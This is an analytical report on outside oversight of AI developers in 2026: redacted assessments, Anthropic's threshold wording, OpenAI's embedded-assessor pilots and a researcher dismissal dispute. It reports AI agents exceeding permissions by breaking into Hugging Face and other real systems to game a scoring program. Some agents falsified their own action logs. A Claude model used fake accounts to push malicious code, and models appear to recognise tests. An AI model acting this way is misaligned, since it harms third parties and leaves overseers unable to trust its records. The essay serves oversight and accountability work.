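METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted passages included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is perhaps METR's most alarming finding, and readers can't check the reasoning behind it.

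Anthropic told METR that it was redacting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason was perhaps narrow, as Anthropic's right to redact had sounded in October, but it covers most of what is interesting in a study of how a company improves its models so quickly. The same exception would probably have removed much less from a study of, for example, how often a model lies about its bookkeeping.

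METR had the right of meta-transparency and used it. It told readers that the redactions mattered, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. In October 2025, METR had gone further and told the public that it thought the redactions were justified.

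Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. But outsiders could have debated those interpretations, as Tadepalli did with the part he could see.

Readers could also easily miss the qualifications that METR did publish. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction is one of the main reasons to be cautious about the finding.

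### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, bears more directly on concealment. It compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what the company wrote privately.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used other numbers in the private version to calculate what one of Anthropic's main indicators implied about the pace of progress, and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than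 as less than two.

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because two is also the figure in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

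Cotra, who works at METR, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, so her view is an informed reading of the public evidence. Anthropic was more cautious. In a document it filed that week to sell shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its August wording, Anthropic kept the distinction between just under two and two, which decided whether it had reached its own threshold. Rounding can't explain that wording, because 1.97 rounded to a whole number is 2.

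Trade secrecy does not explain the omission well either. A competitor might learn something from Anthropic's training figures, but not from an admission that a number described as below two might be above two. The test is whether a company is withholding the details or the fact itself, and the missing sentence was part of the fact.

On the other hand, the public claim matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the company privately thought the truth was probably even lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company had also disclosed in the August document that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products, and had admitted to growing uncertainty about the risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company at the time for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently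 omitting the worst of it".

The omission was misleading, though there have probably been worse. Readers in August could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and they had no way of knowing that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. Even if a factor below 2 was more likely, Anthropic should not have presented it as certain.

It is harder to call this concealment. Rapid progress is not a fault in a model, though a regulator would certainly want to know if a model had crossed a warning threshold. More importantly, Anthropic gave the private text to an outsider whose job was to compare the two versions, and apparently let METR publish the comparison when Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information. A company determined to hide the sentence would hardly have done that. The best description is that Anthropic left out an inconvenient uncertainty,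 and METR used its access to correct the record.

The correction took about twelve weeks. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once would have in nearly six months.

### Anthropic's reasons, and Parliament's request

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions in the November assessment made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

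The second part of this is also a safety argument. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, then publishing a guide to it could do harm even if Anthropic lost no money. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic was about to offer shares to investors, who would pay more for a company with valuable secrets. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions whether safety or commercial interest mattered more, because both would lead to the same ones.

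They can at least see that Anthropic did not remove the main conclusions. Those conclusions were worrying, but they may also have been good advertising, like the dangerous skills Leicht discusses. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish them is therefore fairly weak evidence of its candour.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report in a letter of 27 November from its chair, Liam Byrne. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in a reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White gave the same reasons as McCandlish and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

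Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted the reasons for not publishing the material, but said they did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He is right that White's letter gives reasons only against publication. A better objection would have been that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Even METR, whose work involves handling such secrets, had two security incidents earlier in the year, according to its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

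White did not raise that objection, and Anthropic could address it, for example by letting a few members read the document at its office without taking a copy. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress should go further and compel Anthropic to hand over the full report. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

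## Outside investigations of the 2026 agent incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI or Anthropic got into real computer systems that they had no permission to enter. The best known was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Some of the incidents began in tests that outsiders had built or were running, so those outsiders were participants as well as witnesses. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, but earlier that summer its staff had only six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face break-in.

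### Who noticed and who told the public

Most of the dates below come from the organisations involved. The security company Rescana supplies the dates of the break-in and of OpenAI's search of its logs.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Detected a break-in and contained it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Told the public, without knowing who was responsible |
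| 18–19 July | OpenAI | Found evidence of the attack in its own logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were behind the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosed three incidents involving Claude |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Reported an incident in its own test of Claude Mythos 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI; METR with Redwood Research | Published separate reports on the Hugging Face attack |
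| 9 September | Anthropic | Described a fourth incident, from January |
| 23 October | Anthropic; UK AI Security Institute | Published separate analyses of the institute's incident |

The first witness was the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that a system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters then reported, in an article cited in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, that for a week OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing.

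No outside tester is known to have raised the alarm, and few could have, because the model mainly responsible was an internal-only research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested, was also in the experiment. In June, METR thought OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch anything worse than Sol's earlier misbehaviour. About two weeks later something worse happened, and OpenAI apparently did not notice it for days.

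OpenAI came forward within three days of finding the evidence. This was quick, but OpenAI had reason to expect exposure, because Hugging Face had analysed the attack and law enforcement knew about it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI later added that the agent had got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI also contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

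OpenAI may have been less open about an earlier incident. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers investigating the hijacking of a German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the hijacking by June and had taken steps to cut off access. The senator asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed these incidents.

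A question in a senator's letter is not evidence that the researchers were right. If they were, OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents could misuse other people's websites, and a warning could have helped Hugging Face. That would come closer to concealment than anything OpenAI did in July, though it would still matter how well OpenAI understood the incident in June and whether it had privately told the website's owner.

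### Testers whose own tests went wrong

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the real internet. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

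Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into a real system in January. Having to prepare evidence for METR thus helped Anthropic uncover an incident before METR had read the transcripts.

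Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but with only four, a search that catches 80 per cent of such incidents would still find them all about 41 per cent of the time. All four also came from one partner's tests, so a search that found them might still miss a different kind of incident.

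The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice for hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

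The institute deserves credit for reporting this itself, since readers were bound to ask why it had given a skilled hacking model access to the open internet without the model's usual safeguards. People usually worry that outside testers will go easy on the developer. A tester whose own set-up contributed to an accident also has a reason to play down its own role or put all the blame on the model.

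Anthropic had the opposite temptation, to blame the test. Both organisations published analyses, so readers can compare them. According to XenoSpectrum, they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had recognised that they were being evaluated. Improved training is the more flattering explanation for Anthropic.

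OpenAI said that other incidents involving the institute and the cybersecurity firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### What OpenAI let METR investigate

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted companies to log them systematically and closely examine the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. The next evening, two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, began work at OpenAI's offices.

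Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt set out the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026. OpenAI had originally planned for the investigation to last two days. It invited them back in early August to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller dataset because they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models, as it usually does, and that access was worth about $400,000 for this investigation.

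The investigation covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. It left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The questions were about what the agents did and why, but not about why OpenAI took so long to notice, which Hugging Face and other possible victims would badly want to know.

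OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, and could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

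In a footnote, they admitted they had also been conscious that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their findings. This pressure came from METR's need for access rather than money, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates.

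### What METR found

METR's findings changed the public account of the attack. Earlier reports had assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

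The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a general way to fool the scoring program. According to The Decoder, OpenAI originally reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR instead concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, which suggests that hiding the answers more carefully might not have prevented the attack.

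A more worrying finding was that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which they wrongly expected the scoring program to check for cheating. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. Outside investigators rely heavily on such transcripts, but these were so long and numerous that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

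METR did not check OpenAI's own report or see it before publication, so METR's findings aren't an endorsement of OpenAI's account. They do show that OpenAI would let outsiders publish embarrassing facts about an internal-only model, which no one could have learned by testing its products. However, OpenAI had already admitted the attack, so METR was adding details about a known failure.

METR has published less about Anthropic's incidents, and its list of updates contained no report on them as of 23 November. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues did not investigate the incidents. Any later report may fall under the looser terms that Anthropic announced that month.

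### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on the investigation and on persuading AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

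Two of them had once been outsiders. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Such a background makes it easier to win an assessor's trust, but it could also make an employer worry about what former colleagues tell each other.

The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information for an article about new models that would be harder to monitor, and believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, and asked it to honour Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

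Each also gave an individual account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

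According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied ever sharing, and said the stated reason for his dismissal was a pretext.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

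OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken the policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader wrote much the same in an internal memo, which also praised the three and agreed with their recommendations.

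### How far the accounts conflict

The two sides may disagree more about whether Korbak had permission than about what he did. OpenAI says that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, which implies that the sharing was part of it. Korbak's defence is also more guarded than Balesni's. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he "made every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, and that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI may sincerely believe that he broke a rule, and he may sincerely believe that the rule did not yet exist or did not cover what he did.

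Some evidence weighs against simple retaliation for speaking out. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to pace AI development, and nothing suggests that the company dismissed them all. But the three who were dismissed had been more outspoken than most, and Bot Mutiny notes that all of them had posted publicly in September about pacing AI or safety concerns. Korbak and Balesni also had unusually close contact with outsiders, which gave them more opportunities to break a rule on confidential information and to annoy their managers. The choice of whom to dismiss therefore fits both retaliation and enforcement of confidentiality rules.

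OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they broke or how it protects employees who raise concerns. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account. The researchers mention another rumour, about a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

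An employer has good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but those reasons are weaker when the former employees ask for an explanation. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could do without publishing anything. Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

METR should know what Korbak told it, so it could probably settle part of the dispute, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have had little choice, since the messages presumably contain confidential information and METR hopes to keep working with OpenAI. Even if METR published every message, readers would still need OpenAI's internal rules to judge whether Korbak had broken them.

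### Why investigators need employees who can talk

An outsider who arrives at a company for a few days doesn't know what records exist, how the staff compiled them or what is missing. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in a large project. On their third visit they learned it was the name of an agent that had helped organise the others. If they had left after the two days OpenAI originally planned, they might have published the mistake.

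Employees can correct such errors quickly. They can also tell an investigator that a set of transcripts is incomplete, or that the important evidence lies just outside the agreed dates. Their help is especially useful when some of the transcripts may be false.

A frightened employee can badly harm an investigation without lying. Suppose an investigator asks for all the transcripts from a particular test, and an engineer knows that a related test went wrong in the same way. A confident engineer would mention the second test, but a nervous one might supply only the transcripts requested, or refer the question to a lawyer and reply a week after the investigator has left. The investigator then honestly reports finding nothing else in the records. A contractual right to publish doesn't help, because the investigator never learned about the second test. Formal restrictions on talking to staff can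 have the same effect.

Most of this help is too ordinary to count as whistleblowing, so legal protection for whistleblowers may not reassure the engineer. A clear statement from the company about what its staff may tell an assessor matters more.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

The main evidence that the dismissals frightened other employees comes from Korbak and the other two dismissed researchers, who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. The three probably still had friends at OpenAI and may well have heard this from them. But they named nobody and had an obvious interest in the claim. They also made it within about a week of the first report of their dismissal, which is too soon to show a lasting change.

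No current employee seems to have publicly confirmed the claim. That isn't strong evidence against it, since people who are afraid to talk to METR are unlikely to want to talk to a reporter. OpenAI's memo isn't strong evidence against it either, because managers can sincerely promise not to punish criticism and still fail to convince their staff.

OpenAI did not immediately end its work with METR, as the researchers had feared it would. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR said they found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that OpenAI was still willing to let outsiders report its weaknesses. It is weaker evidence of how freely employees were speaking after the dismissals, because much of the work may have been done before then.

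Even so, the dismissals will probably make other staff less willing to talk to outside groups, whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for them. Two of the three people dismissed say the company faulted them for how they talked to such groups, and their colleagues apparently don't know which conversations it objected to. Cautious colleagues will avoid even conversations that might be allowed. If OpenAI had published the rule that Korbak allegedly broke, the same dismissal might have frightened far fewer people, because they could have checked that their own conduct was allowed.

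The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and its memo agreed with their recommendations. No such rules appear to have become public, but OpenAI could still set them out without discussing anyone's case. METR could test whether the rules work by asking the staff it interviews in its next investigation whether they feel free to answer, and publishing their answers.

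## OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, about six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups whose staff would assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The agreements, which OpenAI called pilots, give assessors more freedom than its 2025 contracts, some of which required written approval for anything an assessor published. They give assessors less access than Sam Altman had promised in September.

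### The promises of September

That month, leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in their plan. Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company with an employee's access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would too. By then, the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

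Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", had no accepted definition. Charnock and colleagues published a detailed proposal nine days later. They wanted assessors to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and examine the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. At about the same time, OpenAI set out its own preferences in four areas and seven principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

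OpenAI had also signed September's White House accord, promising to hire outside safety auditors. That promise is easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can hire an auditor and still show them very little. When OpenAI announced the pilots, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, but he takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. He also credits the company for choosing credible assessors when it didn't have to.

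### Why the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses serious failures. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time the model could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model and what happens after an alarm. Finally, a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

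The July attack supports the argument about internal use and procedures, because it came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company apparently missed it for days. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier joint finding with OpenAI about reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. As training continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to prefer over what the user had asked for. An assessor needs checkpoints from several stages of training to see such a trend.

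Models' ability to recognise tests is a weaker argument for embedding assessors, because a model can recognise an embedded assessor's tests too. But an embedded assessor can also read records of real work.

Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a failure. OpenAI's own staff had full access in July. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it benefits if developers accept its argument, but the argument is sound.

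Apollo turned the argument into a list of what a developer should be able to show. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), "subversion" means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. The developer should be able to claim that:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out
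- the model never attempted it during internal use
- someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

An outsider with only the finished model can look for subversion in tests, but can't check the training data or the logs of internal use. OpenAI adopted these four claims as the subject of Apollo's pilot.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements describe the following arrangements.

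| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that existing tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
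| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | The internal workings of models, which it analyses with its own software |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Transluce agreed to six weeks starting in early December. METR's agreement covers only one training run, but METR may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. Charnock and colleagues recommended three areas: monitoring, alignment and the security controls on agents. The announced subjects cover the first two more clearly than the security controls, which also failed in July.

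Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies either. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second, which would give it a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.

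Apollo has a different conflict of interest, because it sells software for monitoring AI agents and part of its task is to judge whether OpenAI would detect a model's misbehaviour. Finding existing monitoring inadequate would help that business. But Apollo also wants to be invited back, which gives it a reason to judge the monitoring favourably, and readers cannot tell which incentive is stronger.

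OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to do this before showing outsiders its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use the process to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it makes no similar promise about rejected staff.

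OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible if an assessor finds a way to switch off the company's monitoring, since a model or a hacker could use the method until OpenAI fixes the flaw. It is much harder to justify if the assessor finds that OpenAI's tests miss half of a model's lies, because nobody could exploit that in the same way and customers would want to know while they are still using the model.

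If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

This is an improvement on 2022, when Labenz had no approved way to reach the board and lost his place on the red team after he tried. The committee's independence is less certain. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, also sit on the board of the for-profit company. A committee drawn from this board may therefore include people who also have duties to investors. Its members would still be much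 better placed to act on an alarming report than a member of the public who reads a redacted one.

### Results that Transluce may not publish

The agreements also give assessors a right to meta-transparency, meaning they may tell readers what OpenAI refused or redacted and how this affected their conclusions. This right partly makes up for three restrictions on what they can publish.

One of these restrictions in Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish any results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one. Its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released.

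OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities from competitors, but it has previously accepted rules less drastic than a complete ban. When METR studied internal models for its joint risk report in the spring, and again after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could protect its secrets by withholding particular details.

In an invented example, OpenAI has a test that catches 90 per cent of the lies told by a released model but only 40 per cent of those told by an internal-only one. Transluce could publish the 90 per cent figure but not the 40 per cent one. It could add that it had examined another model and was not allowed to discuss the results, which would stop readers from assuming that the 90 per cent applied to every model. But Transluce would have to write the same sentence if the results for the internal model had been good, so readers couldn't tell from it that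 the test had done worse on that model.

Transluce could try to go further and write that the ban had badly affected its conclusions. That would hint that the hidden result was bad, and OpenAI might either allow the hint or treat it as a result in itself. The committee should see both figures, so the ban makes it harder for the public, but not the company's overseers, to learn of a failure.

### What employees tell Apollo

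Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it on the record or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong. An attestation is worth more than a remark over lunch, because OpenAI would be responsible for it if it were false. And employees may speak more freely if they know their words won't appear in a report.

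Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that the system for monitoring agents was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. If the records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI could refuse because the story is embarrassing or because nobody can easily check it.

Apollo's right to report the refusal helps only to a degree. Suppose one in ten of the statements Apollo wants to publish is seriously damaging, and OpenAI refuses to attest to 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others. The chance that a refused statement is seriously damaging is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. That is well above 10 per cent and a good reason to ask questions, but most refusals would still involve statements that aren't seriously damaging. Apollo could reduce the uncertainty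 by describing the statement's subject, unless that is also confidential.

Apollo can also speak only with employees on a list OpenAI approves in advance, though it can ask to add others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before the conversation gets into substance, according to NPR. OpenAI wants to know where its secrets go, but the rule most affects employees who want to raise a concern quietly. After the dismissals, few are likely to come forward if the company will learn that they did. Meta-transparency can't make up for this, because Apollo can't report a conversation that an employee decided not to start.

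### Redactions and unfavourable findings

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two planned reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The weak point is the word "simply". Most bad news from inside a company involves confidential details, so OpenAI will usually have a proper reason to remove something. For example, Apollo might discover that some training examples had rewarded a model for disabling a monitor. OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing the examples, the training method and perhaps the number of examples. Apollo could still report that training had rewarded subversion, but readers would not know whether this happened ten times or ten thousand times.

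Meta-transparency is most useful here because Apollo has seen the evidence and can tell readers whether the redactions make the problem look smaller than it is. Readers still have to trust Apollo's judgement, as they had to trust METR's in its November assessment of Anthropic.

Transluce keeps editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce's announcement contains no promise that OpenAI won't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it can appeal.

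Transluce will also describe its working conditions in the report according to AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which organised September's open letter on embedded evaluators. An assessor who decides alone what to disclose can leave out an awkward condition without readers noticing. A shared standard makes such gaps easier to spot and lets readers compare the terms that different developers offer. However, documenting a bad condition doesn't remove it, and a report could follow AEF-1 and still contain nothing about the model that readers most need to know about.

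### Goodfire's position

Goodfire's pilot is the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to look inside OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

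He also passes on a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more on its own. If this is right, Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI may be willing to pay them a large sum one day, and a report that embarrassed OpenAI could put that at risk. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, because a company that only wanted OpenAI's money could have accepted, but Goodfire could still be hoping for a better offer.

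OpenAI's rules for the pilots include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may deal with part of the problem. Goodfire could help a lot by finding faults for OpenAI to fix. But the public should not count it as a fourth independent witness, because someone who debugs a training run has a stake in the run's success and reports mainly to the people in charge of it.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

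Several researchers complained that the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, also wrote that its own access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

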